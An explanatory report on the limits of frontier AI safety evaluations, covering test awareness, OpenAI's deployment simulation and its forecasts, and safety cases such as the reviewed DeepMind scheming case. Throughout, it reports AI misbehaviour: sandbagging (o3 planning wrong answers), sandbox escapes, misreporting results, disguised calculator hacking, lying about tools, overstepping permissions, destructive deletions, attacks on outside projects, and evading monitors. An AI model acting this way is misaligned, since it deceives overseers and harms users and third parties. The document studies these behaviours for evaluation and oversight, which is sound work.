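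Recognising tests probably doesn't by itself explain the improvement in the sandbox results. If Mythos 5.2 never escaped when it recognised a test and otherwise behaved like Mythos 5, it would have to recognise at least 92% of the scenarios to lower the escape rate from 39% to 3.1%, about twice the 43% recognition rate from the audit. The comparison is rough, because the audit used different scenarios and the tools may miss some cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes. Developers also measure how often models recognise simulated deployments, which matters for forecasting behaviour after release.

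### The version tested and the version released

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first models to reason at length before answering. The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that the model's system card largely described other versions. Some of o1's scores were worse than those of the preview OpenAI had released earlier. Roon, an OpenAI employee, explained that the company had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy from partway through training, which followed instructions less well than the released model.

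OpenAI (2024) wrote in the o1 system card that its results covered the whole o1 family and that the figures for the model in use "may vary slightly". Readers could not tell from this which results came from which version. The main objection from thezvi was that tests on a weaker version can't rule out capabilities in a stronger one.

Testing a more capable version than the one released can be reassuring about the released model's capabilities, but not about its safeguards. The evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that this version was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. If METR judges that the early version probably can't automate Anthropic's research, the released one probably can't either.

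Developers now disclose more about what they tested. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that its results come from the final version unless it says otherwise, and that each section names the configuration tested. It discloses that it analyzed the internal states of an early version, so the study of hidden awareness did not examine the released model. It also discloses that outside testers received different versions, some with harmlessness training and some without.

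When Fable 5.1's safeguards block a request, an older model may answer instead, so even the final version may be only part of what users interact with. Anthropic repeated its behavioural audit with these substitutions enabled and found slightly worse results on several measures, partly because the older model was less well aligned. The repeat audit used about 720 investigations per model, compared with about 4,100 in the main audit.

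Model substitution also caused problems for outside evaluators of Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that when Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8's work.

The developer may also change the system soon after release. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated 9 June 2026. By 11 June, Anthropic had changed how the safeguards on developing frontier language models behaved, and it recorded the change in the card's changelog. Any results from testing the original safeguards were then for a version no longer in use.

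Outside testers may be unable to repeat an evaluation once their access to a model version ends. METR had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview for a limited period in March 2026 and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. METR is developing longer tasks, but it would need renewed access to that version to improve the estimate.

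### Costly trials and irreversible events

Some questions about a model require experts to work with it for days. Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2 had 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 16 in another about rare earths. According to thezvi's account of the system card, 13 participants in the bacteriophage scenario thought they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would say this runs from about 54% to 96%.

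A larger trial would narrow the interval, but the participants' opinions would still not measure how well they would have done alone. The same participants can't repeat the task without the model, because they have already worked on it. A new group would cost as much as the original one, and its members might differ in skill. The teams also had operational problems, caused partly by the products and tools they used. A developer would fix such problems in an automated test and rerun it the same afternoon.

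Irreversible events, such as publishing a model's weights, are harder to handle because a developer can't test its precautions by letting the event happen even once. In its Risk Report, Anthropic makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats from models that its staff use internally, and argues that existing measures would probably prevent catastrophic harm from both. A developer can partly defend against a reversible threat by noticing the harm and undoing it, but defences against an irreversible threat have to work before the harm occurs.

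The developer can still test each part of that defence many times, checking whether an alarm goes off, whether someone responds in time and whether the shutdown works. It also needs to test the parts together, because an alarm does not help if staff let the run continue, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in.

### What a single run can still support

A developer that can run a test only once should decide beforehand what result would count as a failure, which model version to test, how to score it and what would justify excluding a run. thezvi complains that Anthropic did not make the cutoff for failure clear in its biological trials. The scores rose, but Anthropic judged that they had not reached the next risk threshold. Readers could not tell what score would have reached it, and a second trial would not have resolved this.

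Full logs let evaluators correct some mistakes without running the model again. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping everything the agent received, each step it took and its final answer, along with the grader's instructions and decision. They used such logs to re-examine a test of how agents handle airline customers' requests. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how reliably the best agents succeeded on repeated attempts. In another case, METR found that a scoring bug had caused a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

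Logs can also reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming, or sandbagging. OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly" to avoid a penalty for doing too well. Anthropic looked for similar signs in 800 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1, and a grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. These ratings are weak evidence if the model keeps such plans out of its written reasoning.

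Reading the transcripts also changed the mind of peralice, who at first thought that the grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating. The model had in fact misreported the numbers in its own code. Publishing every log would leak the questions, so a developer may prefer to share the logs only with auditors.

Fresh variants of a test can show whether a good score depended on the original questions. But the new questions may be harder, so the evaluator should also give both sets to an older model that could not have seen either. If the older model does equally well on both and the new model does worse on the fresh set, a leak of the original questions is a likely explanation. OpenAI's second exploit test for Astra, built from recently published flaws, was a fresh variant.

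To investigate whether a model recognises a test, Vishwarupe and colleagues would rebuild the task to resemble ordinary use, then remove possible clues one at a time to see which change the model's behaviour. They would also ask people to guess which versions are tests. If people can tell, a model probably can too, but a model may detect clues that people miss. Some tasks, such as competition problems, have no ordinary equivalent, so the difference between the model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use stays unknown for those tasks.

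A second team can check the reasoning even when it can't repeat the test. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Finding the error didn't require running the survey again, and METR then issued an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections.

How much a second team can contribute depends on its access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own August report, so the reviewers could find weak arguments but not errors in data they had never seen. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most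 of the evidence METR had found most informative. The access gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but the redactions left outside readers little opportunity to check them.

If doubts remain, the developer should make a weaker claim. The table applies the approach of Vishwarupe and colleagues to three illustrative claims.

| Claim before the doubt arose | Claim that the run still supports |
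|---|---|
| The model can write a working exploit | It wrote one under the test conditions, so it can |
| The model deceives users in 5% of conversations | It did so in 5% of tests, and the rate in use is uncertain |
| The model deceives users in at most 10% of conversations | It stayed under 10% in tests; if tests suppress deception, the claim about use has to be withdrawn or tested another way |

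Developers could abuse this approach by rewording a claim until the evidence fits it. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want the original and the weaker claim printed side by side, with the reason for the change.

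## Forecasting behaviour before release and checking the forecast afterwards

Claims about how a model will behave in ordinary use are hard to support with tests, but the developer can check them once people start using the model. The clearest attempt so far at such a check is OpenAI's deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI replays past conversations using an unreleased model, forecasts how often the model will misbehave, and compares the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

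Such a forecast is close to the release hypothesis described earlier, since it specifies the model, the users and a rate in advance. Unlike the hypothesis, it counts replies that an automated grader labels as bad, many of which probably hurt nobody.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
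2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI is not yet tracking.
4. OpenAI adds anything new to its list, fixes the grader's instructions for each category, and records the rates as its forecast. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies for harassment, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
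5. After release, OpenAI applies the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it misses how users would have reacted to the new model's answers. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying details. The study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and everything sent through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the main results don't cover agents that write and run code.

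The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a search. Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blinded, because the researchers finalized them before seeing the outcomes. They calculated the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### The three preregistered hypotheses

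Preregistration means filing predictions, and the rules for scoring them, before looking at the outcomes. Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4:

- **H1:** the simulation would forecast rates more accurately than the guess that nothing would change from GPT-5.2.
- **H2:** it would also be more accurate than forecasts from Challenging Prompts, a standard OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave.
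- **H3:** no new type of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies.

Challenging Prompts does not produce a forecast by itself, because its prompts are much harder than ordinary ones. For each category, the researchers fitted a line relating three earlier models' failure rates on the test to their rates in real use, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line fitted to three points is a fairly weak baseline. For extremism, none of the three models had failed any prompts, so the test results provided almost no information for fitting the line.

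The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of incidents, then averaged the scores over the categories. In the table, *p* is the probability of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were really better.

| Version of the forecasts | Simulation against "no change" (H1) | Simulation against Challenging Prompts (H2) |
|---|---|---|
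| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, *p* = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | Better in 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

The results did not support H1 at any stage, and the forecasts that OpenAI filed before release did not clearly support H2 either. After release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts one day before any team member looked at the outcomes. It later found two mistakes, and correcting both made the simulation look worse. One was in the calculation for Challenging Prompts. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had put the "no change" guess at a disadvantage.

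Williams and colleagues report all of this in an appendix and warn against treating the final H2 result as confirmatory. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered" and does not mention the revision. The April forecasts were blinded, but a developer deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts.

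The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, which is consistent with H3. The 0.003% threshold comes from the sample size. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would appear fewer than ten times would be at most 5%.

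This calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The only evidence for this is one retrospective case. GPT-5.1 had introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting the action as a search. The audit would have found this before release, but calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the study, so the audit might well have missed a rarer one.

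### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer may care more about whether a harm will become more or less common than about its exact rate. In the 13 cases where the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which became more common although both methods predicted a decrease.

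In a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the team presents the 92% as a result of its GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two. The other nine cases are retrospective. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where the test showed no change between models and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and Challenging Prompts got 7.

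A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16, a much less striking lead than for the larger changes alone.

OpenAI reports that forecasts of exact rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7. The next table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

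| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

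The method worked best for lying about tools, where the rate tripled and OpenAI could have known this from the forecast before release. It worked worst for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Anyone relying on that forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was about to get three times worse.

The simulation was more accurate than the "no change" guess in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a rate changes little, the "no change" guess is already close, while the simulation's biases still add error.

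A few common behaviours also dominate the average score. The simulation would have beaten the "no change" guess on average if fabricated facts were excluded, and would have lost by more if lying about tools were excluded. Preregistration is meant to prevent dropping an inconvenient category after seeing the results, so H1 still fails. But it fails on one average over 20 categories, and a developer worried about a sudden increase could still reasonably prefer the simulation.

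### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people start using the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come mostly from the environment. They also compared this simulation with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of using older prompts.

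The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was generating replies with software that differed from the real product's. They have since corrected this. The finding is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict its users.

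For the typical category, the rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent conversations. OpenAI measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after launch. Because the rates vary over time, a forecast that was right for those two weeks could be wrong a month later.

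### Recognising the simulation

Because the prompts come from real users, a model is less likely to identify them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of the standard tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py made the standard tests easy to recognise. In most of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

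The researchers also looked for reasoning about graders or monitoring in GPT-5.2's chains of thought. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and between 0.8% and 76% of runs on the standard tests. A commenter on the forum post suggested that the simulated figure is the lowest because models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen less often in a simulation without tools.

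In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A newer model, however, has to continue a conversation after replies written by an older one, and it might detect the difference in style.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent may call hundreds of tools in one session, and many of the results depend on files and servers that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would be too risky, so OpenAI uses a second language model to simulate the tools.

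Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A judge model was shown the real ending of a session beside a simulated one and had to pick the real one. With a basic simulator, the judge wrongly chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

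The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so a new judge might have done better. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it chose the simulated ending 42% to 43% of the time. Read-only access also needs checking before each run, because both OpenAI and Anthropic have been wrong about what their test environments could reach.

### Forecasts from public conversations

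Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversation logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose contributors agreed to its release. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

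Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside group could therefore use WildChat as a rough check on a developer's forecasts for chat. WildChat may be less useful for models other than OpenAI's, because its conversations are with ChatGPT. It also contains little that resembles the work of today's agents.

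### What the simulation cannot forecast

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The break-in rate in the earlier example, one per million conversations, would also be too low to forecast this way. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for that bias. They still recommend dedicated tests for catastrophic harms.

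Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new ability. On 29 September OpenAI launched "dots", agents powered by Astra that stay on and handle recurring work. In a test designed for them, the agent received one task, then several related ones, and had to work out when its permissions had changed. When the number of tasks in between rose from five to ten, the share of runs in which it overstepped its permissions without severe consequences rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. A simulation that regenerates a single reply from an ordinary chat would probably not reveal this.

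A subtler weakness is that OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so anything they miss is left out of both the forecast and the later measurement. If a grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and measured rates might both be 5 per 100,000, and the forecast would look perfect even though the true rate is 10.

To identify deception, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to show what it intended. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) warned that it could become more worried if future models behaved much better, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't determine whether this has happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems. A simulation scored by the same graders can't determine it either.

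New kinds of misbehaviour are harder still to catch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes removing one category of behaviour at a time from the instructions of the company's monitor for coding agents, to test whether the monitor would still detect it. The monitor rated 95% of the serious cases at severity 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave fewer than half of them the rating of 3 that would normally send them to a human reviewer.

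### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts alongside several models since GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, it estimated that 56 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy, not counting the effect of other safeguards. It called the method experimental and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases.

The accuracy of those forecasts is unknown. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, explains that the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real rates. OpenAI promised to prioritise such comparisons. The forecast harassment rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, down from 56, but the drop may be due more to the change in method than to any difference between the models. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of the old simulation and graders until it has checked the old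 forecasts against real rates.

OpenAI also improved the method for GPT-5.6 by simulating both the new model and its predecessor and forecasting the change between them. If the simulation halves the rate of a behaviour for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. OpenAI expected about 40% more disallowed sexual content, about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health, and smaller falls in two kinds of deception. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, with no correction for the number of categories. With 20 categories, about two would pass that test by chance even if nothing had changed.

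The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. This is less reassuring because the earlier simulation underestimated the same behaviour 21-fold, though OpenAI has since rebuilt much of the method.

The forecast that came closest to being confirmed was about coding agents used inside OpenAI. The simulation indicated that Sol would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, Sol could not find three virtual machines that it had permission to delete, so it ran destructive clean-up on three others. Monitoring of staff use showed an increase similar to the one in the simulation. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff already using an early version of Sol, so the match is more like agreement between two measurements than a confirmed prediction.

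For Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and Sol received 73, a gap too large to plausibly be chance. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison using only tasks where neither model showed this awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags. This makes it less likely that Astra had fewer flags because it recognised the simulation, but the comparison can't account for awareness that a model did not write down.

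Flags for credential searches rose, although the total fell. OpenAI considers the results a guide to internal risk and not a direct measure of safety for outside users. Its section on the Astra simulation does not score the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the forum post, the team wrote that "safety evals should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". For ChatGPT use, GPT-5.4 remains the only model with a detailed public scorecard for blinded forecasts.

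### When the decision removes the evidence

A developer that forecasts serious harm and withholds the model never finds out whether the forecast was right, so even a tenfold overestimate would go undetected. A bank has the same problem with loan applicants it turns down, since it can't observe whether they would have repaid.

Over many releases, this makes the developer's record one-sided. It contains only models the developer expected to be acceptably safe, so it can reveal overconfidence but rarely excessive caution. Accurate forecasts for released models are also weak evidence that alarming forecasts for other models were accurate. OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and if it changes the model before releasing it, the behaviour seen after release will be that of the changed version.

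A limited release provides some of the missing evidence. Evidence from the testers who first got Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities can be used to check a forecast about vetted professionals, but not one about criminals. A developer can also watch what happens when a competitor releases a similar model, although the competitor's safeguards and users may differ.

The second problem arises when a forecast leads a developer to release the model with stronger safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. If few attacks follow, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may never have been as great as OpenAI thought. Claims about past events are similarly ambiguous. OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. Tests can make that more or less plausible, but nobody can rerun the original event with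 the safeguards on.

It helps to make two forecasts, one of what the model tries to write or do and one of what gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's published rates are of the first kind. If OpenAI logs replies that a classifier later blocks, it can check this forecast even when the safeguards work perfectly. Safeguards may still lower the first rate, because attackers who keep getting blocked may give up. If a developer responds to a forecast by training the model further, it needs a new simulation of the retrained model.

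For mild harms, a developer could learn more by leaving a new safeguard off for a small, randomly chosen share of users and comparing the results. It could not justify this for safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons, so for those it has to forecast less severe events, as in the earlier break-in example.

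## Checking the argument from the evidence to the release

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have capability tests, a forecast of misbehaviour and figures for how well its safeguards work. A safety case sets out the argument that these together show the release will be safe, since none of them shows it alone. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then.

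### How a safety case fits together

A safety case starts from a top claim about the release. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones until it has evidence for each. It also states the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claims, and the conditions under which the case lapses. The table shows a small invented case for one possible harm, a coding agent breaking into systems outside its task.

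| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | In 30 days of use by business customers, the agent will break into an outside system in at most one task per 100,000 |
| Sub-claim A | The agent will attempt a break-in in at most one task per 1,000 |
| Evidence for A | No attempts in 3,000 test tasks with a tempting target nearby, and none in a replay of 3,000 past customer tasks |
| Sub-claim B | The monitor will stop at least 99% of attempts |
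| Evidence for B | The monitor stopped all 300 attacks that testers staged |
| Assumptions | The agent behaves the same way in tests and in use, and real attempts are as easy to detect as staged ones |
| Lapses if | The developer changes the model, its tools or the monitor; new kinds of customer get access; or staff see attempts in more than one task per 1,000 |

The top claim comes from multiplying the two limits. If the agent attempts a break-in once in 1,000 tasks and the monitor misses one attempt in 100, a break-in succeeds once in 100,000 tasks. By the rule of three, each set of tests is just large enough to support its limit.

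The multiplication is valid only if the monitor stops real attempts as often as staged ones. A model that hides its intentions from testers may also hide them from the monitor. If the monitor then stops only half of the attempts, break-ins will succeed once in 2,000 tasks, which is 50 times the limit, even though sub-claim A is true.

### When two results share an assumption

Sub-claim A seems well supported because two different tests agree. A model that attempted a break-in once in 1,000 tasks would pass each test about 5% of the time. If the tests were independent, it would pass both only about 0.25% of the time.

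But both tests are reliable only if the agent doesn't behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an unsafe model would recognise both tests and behave well throughout. Its chance of passing both is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0025, or about 10%, which is about 40 times the earlier figure of 0.25%. With only one of the tests, the chance would have been 14.5%, so the second test helped very little. Adding more tests with the same weakness could not bring the chance below 10%.

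The developer needs evidence that would still hold if the assumption were false. For example, it could cut off network connections the agent doesn't need, which would limit harm however the agent behaved in tests. Listing the assumptions next to each piece of evidence, rather than all together at the end, makes shared assumptions easier to find.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances. Tests suggested that Gemini was deficient in both, though a deficiency in either would have been enough to support the argument.

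Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe an outside review of this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They work at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

The team used Assurance 2.0, a method from safety engineering in which reviewers search for "defeaters", or reasons why a step in the argument might fail. Members first read the case separately to avoid groupthink. They then examined its scope and logic, worked out for themselves how the system could cause severe harm, and wrote three counter-cases to parts of the argument. They tried to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to offset a developer's tendency to look for evidence that it is safe.

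Many of the defects concerned what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion. The case applied to "internal deployment", but it was unclear whether this meant deployment to some DeepMind teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether the "model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

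The reviewers found that the safety case did not adequately state when it would stop being valid, and they wanted it to specify what behaviour would invalidate it. The case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, including situational awareness. DeepMind would probably be trying to increase situational awareness, because it makes a model more useful.

The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It described its support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. As counterexamples, they cited a faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than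 $460 million within 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's is above it, at an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both incidents show that one bad change can cause losses this large when ordinary controls fail. Because both were accidents, they don't show that a deliberate saboteur would have gone undetected. But a scheming model might only need to make one such change look like a mistake, which probably takes less stealth than the most skilled humans have.

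As in the invented example above, both results in this case could be wrong for the same reason. Both came from tests of behaviour, and DeepMind had not shown that Gemini wasn't deliberately underperforming. The conclusion holds if just one of the two abilities is missing, but this provides less of a safety margin than it seems to, because deliberate underperformance could have hidden both. The reviewers added that the stealth tests were less independent of one another than a reader might assume from how many there were.

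Barrett and colleagues used verbal grades instead of likelihood ratios in their main findings, because the ratio estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They rated the tests as "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim that it lacked them in deployment. A precise ratio is hard to defend for a whole safety case, though it may be reasonable for a single well-understood test.

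The reviewers also read DeepMind's safety framework and the document published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not tell whether the safety case had informed the release decision or was only exploratory research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it as research, the lack of some documents is less of a failing, but the problem with the stealth premise remains. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

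DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. The main text of the review reports no comments from DeepMind on the findings.

### Results with and without safeguards

Suppose a released model answers only 2% of a set of dangerous biology questions correctly. It may lack the knowledge or be refusing to share it. A reviewer needs to know which, because a jailbreak can overcome a refusal but can't supply missing knowledge.

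For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should test each model both without safeguards and with them. The test without safeguards approximates what someone could do after stealing the weights or bypassing the safeguards. The test with safeguards gives only a lower bound on possible harm, because nobody can try every jailbreak. The table summarises the paper's conclusions from each pair of results.

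| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to offer through an API or with open weights | May be safe now, but safeguards must improve before a more capable model |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe through a restricted API, but not with open weights | Not safe to release in any form without stronger safeguards |

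Placing a model in the top row reliably requires good elicitation, since a weak test could put a dangerous model there. The reliability of a left-column placement depends on how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards.

Bowen and colleagues found that developers rarely reported results both with and without safeguards, though OpenAI's system card for o1 did. Google reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not state how often that version still refused. Outside evaluators mostly had access to models with safeguards on.

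In a test reported in December 2026, AISI gave models a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' security features, and no security team was defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But a larger budget or human guidance might have made them more effective. The result is strong evidence that the models can attack a well-protected network, but no evidence of whether the safeguards in OpenAI's products would stop a customer from using the models to do so.

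### Two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI and AISI both tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assigned task, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI's test, mentioned earlier, used a honeypot (a target planted to see whether a model will attack it). AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) gives AISI's full results.

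| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's supply-chain test |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | Some of the hardest ExploitGym problems | Difficult hacking challenges, after earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden shortcut | Stealing the answer from a planted service in the test's own infrastructure | Attacking open-source projects through internet access that seemed to be on by accident |
| Setting | Two kinds of planted service | 100 scenarios, with another language model simulating the tools |
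| Safeguards | Off | Cyber classifiers off |
| What the rates below count | Substantial attacks on the planted service | Attempts to deliver malicious code to an outside project |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29% |

These results don't conflict as measurements, because a model can leave the test's infrastructure alone and still attack an outside project. OpenAI warns in the system card that the honeypot test provides limited evidence about other tasks.

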